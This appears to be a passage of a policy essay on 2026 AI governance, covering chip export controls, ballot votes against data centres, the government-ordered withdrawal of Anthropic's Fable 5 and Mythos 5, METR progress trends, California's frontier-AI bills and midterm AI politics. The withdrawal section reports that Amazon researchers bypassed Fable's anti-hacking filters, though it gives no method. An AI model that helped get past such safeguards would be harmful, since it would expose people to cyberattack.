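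Old stockpiles also make the effect of export controls harder to judge. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s, which China could buy legally until the rules changed in late 2023. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release in January 2025. A ban on sales doesn't remove the chips a company already has, so its full effect may take years to appear. DeepSeek also made its training unusually efficient, and the shortage of chips gave it a strong reason to do so.

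Smuggling adds an unknown number of chips to China's supply. In *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026), the commentator Michael Parekh describes smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation as China's three sources of American help. He says that Washington and the American AI companies acted against all three in November 2026, and suggests that the American lead could grow to about nine months, from between three and six. If it does, the controls will look more effective, but nobody will be able to tell which source mattered most, because all three were cut at once.

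### The gap without controls

China would have had less compute than the United States even without export controls. The analyst Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese laboratories are short of compute because of both the controls and a lack of capital. Brookings, a Washington think tank, notes that Alibaba plans to spend a little over $53 billion on AI in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. Four American companies together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. Brookings adds that Chinese policymakers care more than American companies about efficiency and spreading AI through the economy, so some of the difference in spending reflects different aims.

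The formula gives a rough estimate of how much the controls may have lengthened China's lag. If the United States would have had four times as much compute as China without them, the lag would have been about eight months instead of twelve, so the controls added about three and a half. If it would have had twice as much, the lag would have been four months, and the controls added almost eight. Renting compute, distillation and a different split of compute between training and serving would shorten the lag in every case.

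Even the four-to-one guess is uncertain, because access to chips affects access to capital. Investors might have given Chinese companies more money if those companies could have spent it on the best hardware. Wang points out that American laboratories' compute and revenue also help them recruit researchers from China. On the other hand, Chinese companies would have had less reason to buy from Huawei if they could have bought freely from NVIDIA. The controls may therefore reduce China's compute this decade but strengthen its chip industry in the next.

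So far the controls have probably delayed China's best models by some months, and have done more to limit how many people and companies can use them. They are likely to have little effect on when the first AGI is built, because the leading laboratories are American and, when TSMC's factories are full, blocking sales to China frees capacity to make chips for American companies.

The same controls might matter much more later. Parrack argues that as AI improves, compute increasingly provides speed and manpower, because a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. If that is right, the modest capability gap of 2026 is a poor guide to the gap during takeoff.

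Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States can't. If American compute stayed divided equally among four companies and China put all of its own into one project, each American company's advantage would fall from a factor of 7.2 to 1.8. The United States could respond by pooling too, but that would also require a political decision.

### Votes against data centres

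China is short of chips but has surplus electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a huge expansion of Chinese power generation that could help China narrow the gap. American companies have the chips but increasingly struggle to find sites where they can power them.

On 3 November 2026, the day of the congressional midterms, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres. The news site Political Wire reported this count, which came from CNBC, in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry lost 40 of the votes and won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents mostly complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to the news organisation Capital B. People who want to slow AI for fear of superintelligence therefore have allies who may drop their opposition once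 a developer offers to pay for a new power line.

Losing 40 of 41 votes is a heavy defeat, but it is weaker evidence of nationwide opposition than it seems, because measures usually reach a ballot where opponents have already organised. The United States has more than 3,000 counties and about 19,500 municipalities, and a developer needs approval from only some of them.

A state or national ban would be harder to avoid. Maine's legislature passed a temporary moratorium on large data centres in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, objecting that it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill. Legislators in New York and several other states have also proposed moratoria. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction nationwide until Congress passed AI safeguards.

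Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, estimated that by March 2025 local opposition had blocked $18 billion of American data-centre projects and delayed another $46 billion. It counted $98 billion blocked or delayed in the following three months. These sums overstate the loss of compute because developers often apply in several places to build one data centre, and a delayed project may still open.

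### How much compute refusal could remove

The International Energy Agency expects the world's data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from about 485 in 2025. It attributes roughly three-quarters of the increase to AI, or about 386 terawatt-hours a year, which is equivalent to 44 gigawatts of continuous demand. A very large data centre, running constantly at one gigawatt, would account for about 2.3% of this AI-related increase. To cut the increase by a tenth, opponents would have to stop four or five such projects and prevent anyone from building replacements anywhere.

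The agency's projection already allows for shortages of grid connections, power equipment, memory and chip packaging (the step that joins processors to their memory). The agency says planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, and that some will never be built. The effect of a local refusal depends on which shortage is tightest. Suppose companies can get enough chips for ten data centres next year and have fourteen sites with power. Opponents could block four sites without reducing the compute companies install, but blocking a fifth site would reduce it by a tenth.

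Nobody knows how many spare sites there are for data centres. If chip packaging is the tightest constraint, most refusals only change where data centres are built, but if power is the tightest constraint, each refusal reduces the available compute, at least for a while. Grid connections also depend partly on politics, since public officials approve power lines and decide who pays for them. Voters can therefore restrict AI by rejecting a transmission line, even if they never vote on a data centre.

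Even a substantial loss of new computing capacity might not delay AI for long at present rates of growth. Bogaart and colleagues report that new capacity doubles every nine months. If opposition permanently removed a fifth of all new capacity but did not change the growth rate, the industry would reach each level of new capacity about three months later. Removing half would delay it by nine months. A nationwide halt would have a larger effect, because it would stop growth in the country that has received most of the world's AI compute.

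### Stopping construction or moving it

In August 2025, after residents objected, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously not to annex the land for a large data centre called Project Blue. Annexation would have given the data centre city water. The developer still planned to build on the site, which lay outside the city limits, but redesigned the cooling so that it would need far less water.

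Developers can also move projects across borders. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much land and electricity, and began allowing a few again in 2022. Developers went to Johor, across the strait in Malaysia, which had hardly any data centres in 2021 and soon became one of Asia's fastest-growing markets. Chinese companies were among those renting compute there, and Malaysia is now one of the five countries in Washington's November rule.

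American refusals to allow data centres could have a similar effect. If companies can't build at home, they will look for countries with spare electricity and willing governments, and the compute will then be subject to those governments' laws and within reach of their police. The November rule gives Washington some influence over this, although American companies may get exceptions. A town that votes down a data centre could therefore slightly change which country has power over advanced AI, with little effect on when it arrives. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would also ban exports of AI chips to countries that lack comparable safeguards, which is meant to stop companies from building there instead.

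## The June 2026 withdrawal of two AI models on government orders

Chip controls and votes against data centres restrict what companies need to build AI. In June 2026 the Trump administration applied export law to two finished models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic cut off every customer's access to them within hours. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the government's action as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

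### From release to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable, which had filters to block requests that looked like hacking. Mythos had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations for defensive security work. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026) puts the number of these organisations at 150.

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way round some of the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

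| Date (2026, Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs an executive order on early government access to frontier models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June, about 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable |
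| 26 June | Commerce lets selected American organisations use Mythos again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable returns worldwide |

The letter barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing the models, including those who worked for Anthropic. Citizens and permanent residents could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all users.

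The controls lasted 18 days. Fable's users were without access slightly longer, from late on 12 June until 1 July. The selected users of Mythos waited 14 days. They included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The letter of 26 June also let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos again, as Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

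### Two accounts of 12 June

The government says it faced a serious danger and an uncooperative company. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the models and failed to persuade it. The official believed the models needed to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, perhaps within a few weeks. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said the bypass made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. eWeek reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) checked Amazon's findings and agreed that someone could remove the safeguards. A senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to a Politico report quoted in Mowshowitz's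 *The Once And Future Fable #2*.

Anthropic says officials demanded a shutdown without explaining the threat. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that the letter gave no specifics and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told officials the release date several times and nobody had objected. Anthropic later tested older and weaker models, including some from competitors, and reported that they could find the same software flaws. It showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

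Both accounts of the afternoon may be accurate. A 90-minute deadline set at one o'clock would have passed at half past two, and the letter came almost three hours later, so there was time for both an ultimatum and hours of pleading.

Anthropic has published much more evidence about the danger than officials have, though a good deal of it comes from its own tests. The two sides were partly addressing different questions. Anthropic examined what Amazon's researchers had obtained, which seems to have been unremarkable. Officials worried about what somebody might obtain next, since only filters separated the public model from Mythos. A harmless bypass can still be a sign of weak safeguards. Anthropic replied that it had warned of small bypasses when it released Fable, and that nobody had found one that broadly unlocked the model's hacking abilities.

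The settlement slightly favours the company's version. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new filter stops the technique Amazon described in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests than before. It adds that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The case for an emergency order looks weaker if they thought this of the old safeguards, but this is Anthropic's account of their opinion, and the department has not published the evidence it acted on.

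### The export-control letter

The Commerce Department administers export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its regulations cover technology as well as goods, and they treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The department can also notify a company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for some activity. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation.

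According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce fairly regularly sends these letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never sent one this broad. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which is based on Bloomberg's copy of the letter.

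The legal basis for the orders is doubtful. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal framework plausible on its face but far from clear on whether using a model remotely counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. A customer sends a question over the internet and receives an answer without ever seeing the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release of it, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

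The government's best reply is probably that distillation lets a foreign company extract some of the technology from Fable's answers alone. The Harvard essay counters by analogy that the deemed-export rule exempts ordinary software in the form that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the original code from it. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

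Lutnick's choice of regulation was also odd. It covers military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including China and Russia, yet his letter applied to the citizens of every foreign country. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked him for the evidence of an unacceptable military-intelligence risk and asked whether other models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which made the legal question much less urgent but left it unresolved.

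The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have given Lutnick a firmer legal basis, because it put model weights on the control list. But a control on weights would have affected only people who could access them, such as Anthropic's foreign researchers, and not ordinary users.

Herd had imagined a government taking charge of an AI company by sending a few armed officials, but in June a letter was enough. It worked quickly because Anthropic is an American company, kept the model on servers it controlled, and chose to obey at once. Export rules generally exempt software that anyone can download, so a similar letter could not have recalled an open-weight model such as Kimi once people had copies. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the frontier, so a government that relies on this power can keep a given capability from the public only temporarily.

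### The executive order and older powers

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed a much gentler order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it, the director of the NSA uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners with officials. The order also sets up a clearinghouse through which government and industry can coordinate fixing software flaws.

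All of this is voluntary. The order rules out any reading that would authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", wording that Axios credits to Sacks. It also cites no statute that could have supported compulsion. A May draft had allowed the government 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

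Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days run before the release to trusted partners, and that the order sets no deadline for public release, a gap much press coverage missed. A company and the government could therefore agree to limit a powerful model to a small group indefinitely.

Presidents have older powers as well, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* surveys. The most promising is the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that lets a president direct industry for the sake of national defence. It has three parts that matter here:

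- The president can demand information from companies. The Biden administration used this power to make AI developers report on training runs and safety tests.
- The president can approve voluntary agreements between companies, which protects them from antitrust suits. Such an agreement could include a joint pause, or a limit on how fast training runs grow.
- The president can allocate scarce materials and services. In theory a president could reserve chips for developers that meet safety conditions, but no administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War.

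Congress has to keep renewing the act, and the 2019 renewal ran only until September 2025. Another law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, allows a president to block dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. But it exempts "informational materials", and a court might decide that the exemption covers a model's answers.

The institute concludes that these powers do not amount to a comprehensive system for licensing frontier AI, which would almost certainly need new legislation. As the June withdrawal showed, a government can stop one product from one company without such a system, but it has no settled procedure for deciding which products to stop.

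### Whether a licensing system followed

On 26 June, the day Commerce relaxed its ban on Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names officials knew. Sam Altman said he had planned open access but the government had asked for a limited preview. The administration cleared a general release on 8 July.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that the government now decides when companies may release their best models. It cites the treatment of GPT-5.6 and a framework for frontier models that the administration reportedly finished in August but declined to publish. The think tank thinks OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. It fears that a president could secretly favour companies his family had invested in, or give one political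 party early access to a new model.

The administration disputes this, at least in its order, which disclaims licensing. An official told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' existing models as threats, because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. But the same official said that any model at or above that level would need to go through the administration first, which is close to what most people would call a licence.

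The "chokepoint" essay, which Just Security published before the withdrawal, raises a different objection. It argues that leading companies may welcome an arrangement like this, because officials label them trusted partners while smaller competitors struggle to get in. OpenAI was already planning to lobby for mandatory evaluations of advanced models. If the essay is right, fear may have played a smaller part in the company's cooperation over GPT-5.6 than the Center for American Progress assumes.

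"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of the summer of 2026, when two leading companies in a row waited for official approval, but it is less clear that this amounts to a system. A licensing system normally has published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal, and Lutnick's letter of 30 June included none of these. In it, he reserved the right to reimpose controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments, which included working with the government on standards for future releases. Companies therefore have to guess what officials will object to, and a cautious one may submit more than a written rule would require.

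Both sides in the June dispute accept government power over releases in principle. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a process that would let the government block dangerous models, with protections against favouritism. Anthropic complained that Lutnick had acted without any such process.

### Personalities and timing

Much about 12 June could easily have gone differently. Amazon's chief executive reportedly raised the matter personally with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, which made it harder to believe that only security was at stake. After the shutdown, an official complained to Axios that the company "screwed us". People in the administration were also annoyed that Anthropic had consulted a security expert whom they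 considered a radical Democrat. Lutnick addressed his first letter to Amodei but sent the ones that eased the controls to another executive, Tom Brown. Spencer Fane interprets this as a way to negotiate around Amodei, whom the administration disliked.

The timing also mattered, because Trump's order had given agencies 60 days to design tests and a procedure for frontier models, and on 12 June they still had neither. If Amazon's report had arrived in September, officials could have compared Fable with other models on a common test and might have concluded that only a filter needed repair.

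Who in the government assessed the threat is still in dispute. eWeek reported an NSA check, but Mowshowitz quotes the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who saw no sign in the early coverage that technical experts at the NSA or at Commerce's testing centre had been involved. Mowshowitz openly sides with Anthropic on most points, but he thinks the company should have taken the model down when asked and argued afterwards. He guesses that Amodei would have agreed if officials had told him plainly what would happen otherwise.

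If that guess is right, the clash of personalities decided less than it appears to have, because Fable would have gone offline that Friday anyway, voluntarily and perhaps for a shorter time. The Center for American Progress, despite its criticism, concedes that another administration might have taken similar action against Mythos. A model that can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the best human experts is likely to alarm any government. The way the government intervened seems most contingent. It acted against one company, over a disputed report, with a legal tool designed for other purposes.

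Mowshowitz finds some encouragement in the affair because the government accepted the losses overnight and went further than nearly all safety advocates had dared to propose. People often dismiss proposals to restrain AI on the grounds that no government would accept such losses. The affair is good evidence about political will in an emergency of a few weeks, but weaker evidence about a halt lasting years, which would bring far greater losses. Both sides also wanted a quick settlement from the start.

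### Whether development slowed

METR tracks progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons on largely software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

The pace was about the same before the withdrawal, so the trend shows no sign of a slowdown after June. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post written after METR revised its method in January 2026, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year. That rate means a doubling every 12/log₂10 months, which is also about 3.6. The post expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, but for reasons unrelated to governments.

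It probably wouldn't show one even if there had been one. Eighteen days is 0.59 months. If every laboratory in the world had stopped all research for that long, time horizons would now be lower by a factor of

2^(0.59/3.6) ≈ 1.12.

A model that would have reached 27 hours would reach about 24, a difference much too small for the measurements to detect. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 an upper bound 2.3 times its central estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an independent reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), finds that plausible errors in the human completion times could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

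The doubling time is more robust, changing by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. But a complete worldwide halt of 18 days would lengthen a doubling time measured over one year by only 5%, from 3.6 to about 3.8 months, and the real interruption was far smaller.

The order probably had some effect on research inside Anthropic. Foreign researchers lost access to the company's best model for two weeks, and other staff had to build a new filter and negotiate with officials. But the letter named two finished models and did not forbid training new ones. American staff could lawfully keep using Mythos for research, and with customers cut off, the company had spare chips for experiments. It isn't obvious whether the disruption or the extra computing capacity had the larger effect. Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, by early September, but nobody outside the company knows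 when it would have come out without the order.

A proper estimate of the order's effect would need a comparison group of similar companies that the order did not touch, and none exists. OpenAI is the closest match, but it restricted its own release at the government's request two weeks later. Every other American developer could read about the letter and may have changed its plans. Other factors also affected progress in those months, including more compute and, at Anthropic, the growing use of AI in research, to which METR attributes most of the recent acceleration. That acceleration could have hidden a real slowdown in June. Even a clear dip in the trend would be ambiguous, because METR plots models by release date, so holding back a finished model would look the same as not having finished it.

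Regular government reviews could have a more lasting effect than the June order. If a developer waits 30 days before releasing each model but uses it for research in the meantime, its work need not slow. But at the current doubling rate, time horizons grow by about a fifth in 30 days, so the public would always be using somewhat weaker models than those the developer and the government had.

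## Elections, polls and lobbying as limits on policy

The Trump administration, which forced Fable offline in June 2026, had begun its term by repealing the federal government's main rules for frontier models. President Biden had set those rules in an executive order in October 2023. They required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, and Trump did so on his first day in office, 20 January 2025.

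Technology can hardly explain the repeal, since AI had not suddenly changed and the repeal had been promised six months earlier. If Kamala Harris had won the 2024 election, the order would almost certainly have stayed. This is a very clear case of an election changing an AI policy. It is less clear that the order had affected the path to AGI, because it mostly required information and did not limit what companies could train or release.

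The change also didn't last. When Mythos alarmed officials in 2026, Trump's administration sought early access to frontier models and then restricted two of them. The president was the same, so the state of the technology better explains this reversal.

### California's two bills

California reversed itself on regulating frontier AI models without any change of officeholder. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote both bills. A commenter on *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* lists SB 53's main terms and calls the bill "watered-down".

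| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Required, with a redacted version made public | Required and public, plus a report before each release |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | Not forbidden |
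| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, more for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

For the cheapest model that SB 1047 covered, a first fine could have reached $10 million, ten times SB 53's maximum.

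In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. That objection can't fully explain the veto, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, also singles out models by size, with the same threshold. AI had also become much more capable by then, but SB 53 was much milder than SB 1047, and it would probably have been stricter if greater capability had led him to sign.

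The companies' attitude had changed too. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, whereas Anthropic endorsed SB 53, much of which required what the largest laboratories already did voluntarily. An expert group that Newsom convened after the veto had also recommended an approach based on transparency. SB 53 most likely became law because Wiener removed the parts that the industry and the governor would not accept. Politics limited the policy through lobbying and one governor's judgement, while voters played little visible part.

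### The 2026 midterms

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won control of Congress, as Chow reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026). Democratic candidates who took a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). On the same day the industry lost all but one of the local votes on data centres.

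Groups on both sides of the AI debate spent heavily through super PACs, political committees that may spend without limit if they do not coordinate with candidates. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts the total at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from groups that want light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want stronger safeguards or less power for AI companies. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes another tracker's count of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. These sums are large for a new issue but small for a national election. Elon Musk alone gave more than $400 million, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026).

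Leading the Future is the biggest network on the industry's side. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. It wants a single national law that overrides state laws such as SB 53. Its main opponent, Public First, has received $40 million from Anthropic and supports candidates of both parties who favour binding rules. Two smaller groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, mainly attack candidates they consider too close to the industry.

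The table gives the general-election results that Gage lists, leaving out most of the safe seats.

| Group | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Backed 3 Republicans in competitive races | All lost |
| Alliance for a Better Future (pro-industry) | Backed 3 Republicans for the Senate | All lost |
| Public First | Backed 4 Democrats | All won |
| Public First | Backed 5 Republicans | 4 lost |
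| Tomorrow Together | Opposed 6 Republicans | All lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed 4 Republicans and 1 Democrat | All lost |

Knowing a candidate's party would have predicted nearly all these results, and knowing the candidate's position on AI would have added little. Public First backed nine candidates for the same reason, and all its Democrats won while all but one of its Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, Public First supported the Republican and Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won. The first two rows and the last two could be used to argue that voters punished the AI industry, but Public First's results suggest that party is a simpler explanation.

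The perfect record of the two attacking groups is also weaker evidence of their influence than it seems. Both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the eleven defeats in their combined record involved ten people, nine of them Republicans. Even if the groups had no effect, each of those nine might have had an 80% chance of losing in such a bad year for the party. If the races were independent, all nine would then lose 13% of the time (0.8⁹). The real chance would be higher, because a national swing pushes every race in the same direction. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California, is a Democrat, so a Democratic wave can't explain his defeat, but one race is very little evidence.

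Voters had plenty of other reasons to turn against Republicans. In the *National Pre-election Study* (2026), a survey of 3,915 likely voters at the end of October, 60% disapproved of Trump's performance, 64% thought the country was on the wrong track and 46% called the economy poor.

Curi reports that Public First and Leading the Future spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but that their television and digital ads largely avoided AI. A voter who rejected a candidate after seeing an ad about immigration or prices was not judging AI policy.

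Candidates' own campaigns brought up the industry. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found 136 federal and gubernatorial races with paid advertising about holding technology companies accountable, compared with only two such ads between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies and wants Democrats to keep running on this message. But it reasonably argues that campaigns test messages before spending heavily on them, and that many strategists must therefore have expected this one to work.

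It is unclear whether campaign ads about data centres helped candidates win votes. *It was a data center election after all* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, which left Democrats little to distinguish them. Alternatively, Democrats in difficult districts may have been more willing to try a new message. A convincing test would randomly assign such ads among similar candidates of the same party in similar districts, but no campaign has an incentive to run that experiment.

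### What the money could buy

The most expensive contest was the June primary for a safe Democratic seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's law on frontier models, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target without getting a representative who agreed with it. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had helped "to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

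Election results are a poor measure of the industry's influence, because political money can affect policy without changing who wins. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. That money could hardly change who won, but the winners may be more willing to take a donor's calls. The prospect of an $8 million campaign may also discourage a state legislator from writing the next bill like Bores's, and there is no way to count the bills that were never written for this reason.

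Donations to the president probably mattered more. The Brockmans gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Greg Brockman was among the executives who had lunch at the White House in September 2026, though OpenAI is important enough that it might well have received an invitation without the donation.

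### How much voters care

Polls give very different impressions of how important AI is to Americans, and most of the difference comes from the wording.

| Poll | People asked | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | Midterm voters, November 2026 | How much AI and data centres affected their vote | 56% said they were a crucial or major factor |
| NBC News | Voters, October 2026 | Most important issue facing the country | 3% said AI data centres |
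| Reuters/Ipsos | National sample, 17–20 September 2026 | Whether slowing AI development would be good | 55% said it would |
| Bryson Gillette, a public-affairs firm | 1,000 registered voters, late September 2026 | Whether companies should build superintelligent AI | 58% were opposed |

The 56% and 3% figures can both be accurate, because a voter can call prices, immigration, health care and data centres all major factors but can name only one most important issue. The exit-poll question also combined AI with data centres, so people angry about electricity bills and people afraid of superintelligence would have given the same answer.

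With 1,000 respondents, random sampling error is only about 3 percentage points either way, so chance can't explain such a large gap between answers. It probably doesn't explain the majority against superintelligence either. But *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) notes that the survey defined superintelligence for respondents as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. Many may never have thought about it before, and opinions formed during a survey may change during a campaign.

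Sponsors with an interest in the result commissioned some of the most striking polls. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that Climate Power, an advocacy group, publicised an exit poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters. Seth Herd relies on a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by roughly ten to one. Few people choose "no regulation" of anything dangerous when the alternative is safety standards, so the poll does not show what respondents would give up to have those standards.

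Votes are better evidence than stated opinions of how much an issue matters to voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed a data centre in their own community. Most of these opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed data centres but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates, so the issue evidently mattered less to them than their party.

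A small group of voters who care a great deal can still influence politicians. Suppose 3% of voters, who would otherwise split evenly, decide on AI alone, and three-quarters of them support the candidate who promises restrictions. That candidate's margin improves by 3% × (0.75 − 0.25), or 1.5 percentage points, which could decide a close race. A shift of that size would have made little difference to the national result in 2026, when the pre-election study had Democrats nine points ahead. If 7% decided on AI alone, the gain would be 3.5 points, and few candidates in competitive seats could ignore it.

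Public opinion limits some policies more than others. A politician who welcomes a data centre now takes a risk, because local opponents will notice and remember. Voting against a licensing system for frontier models is much less risky, even though most voters might tell a pollster they favour one.

### Trump's answer to the slowdown calls

Like the public, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk wanted slower progress, and in September 2026 they all called for the industry to slow down. Two days later, Trump told reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He blamed "negative forces" for exaggerated warnings (NPR, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). By the next day he was arguing that the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI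 Slowdown*).

Trump faced unusual pressure when his former strategist, Steve Bannon, and Senator Bernie Sanders jointly urged the government to slow the AI race, according to Oliphant (2026) in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*.

On 29 September, five weeks before the election, Trump signed an accord with the heads of the leading AI companies. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company would set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the results. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and the companies were already taking some of these steps. The accord also says that turning the steps into law might make sense over time. On the same day, Trump promised never to "stifle"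 the technology.

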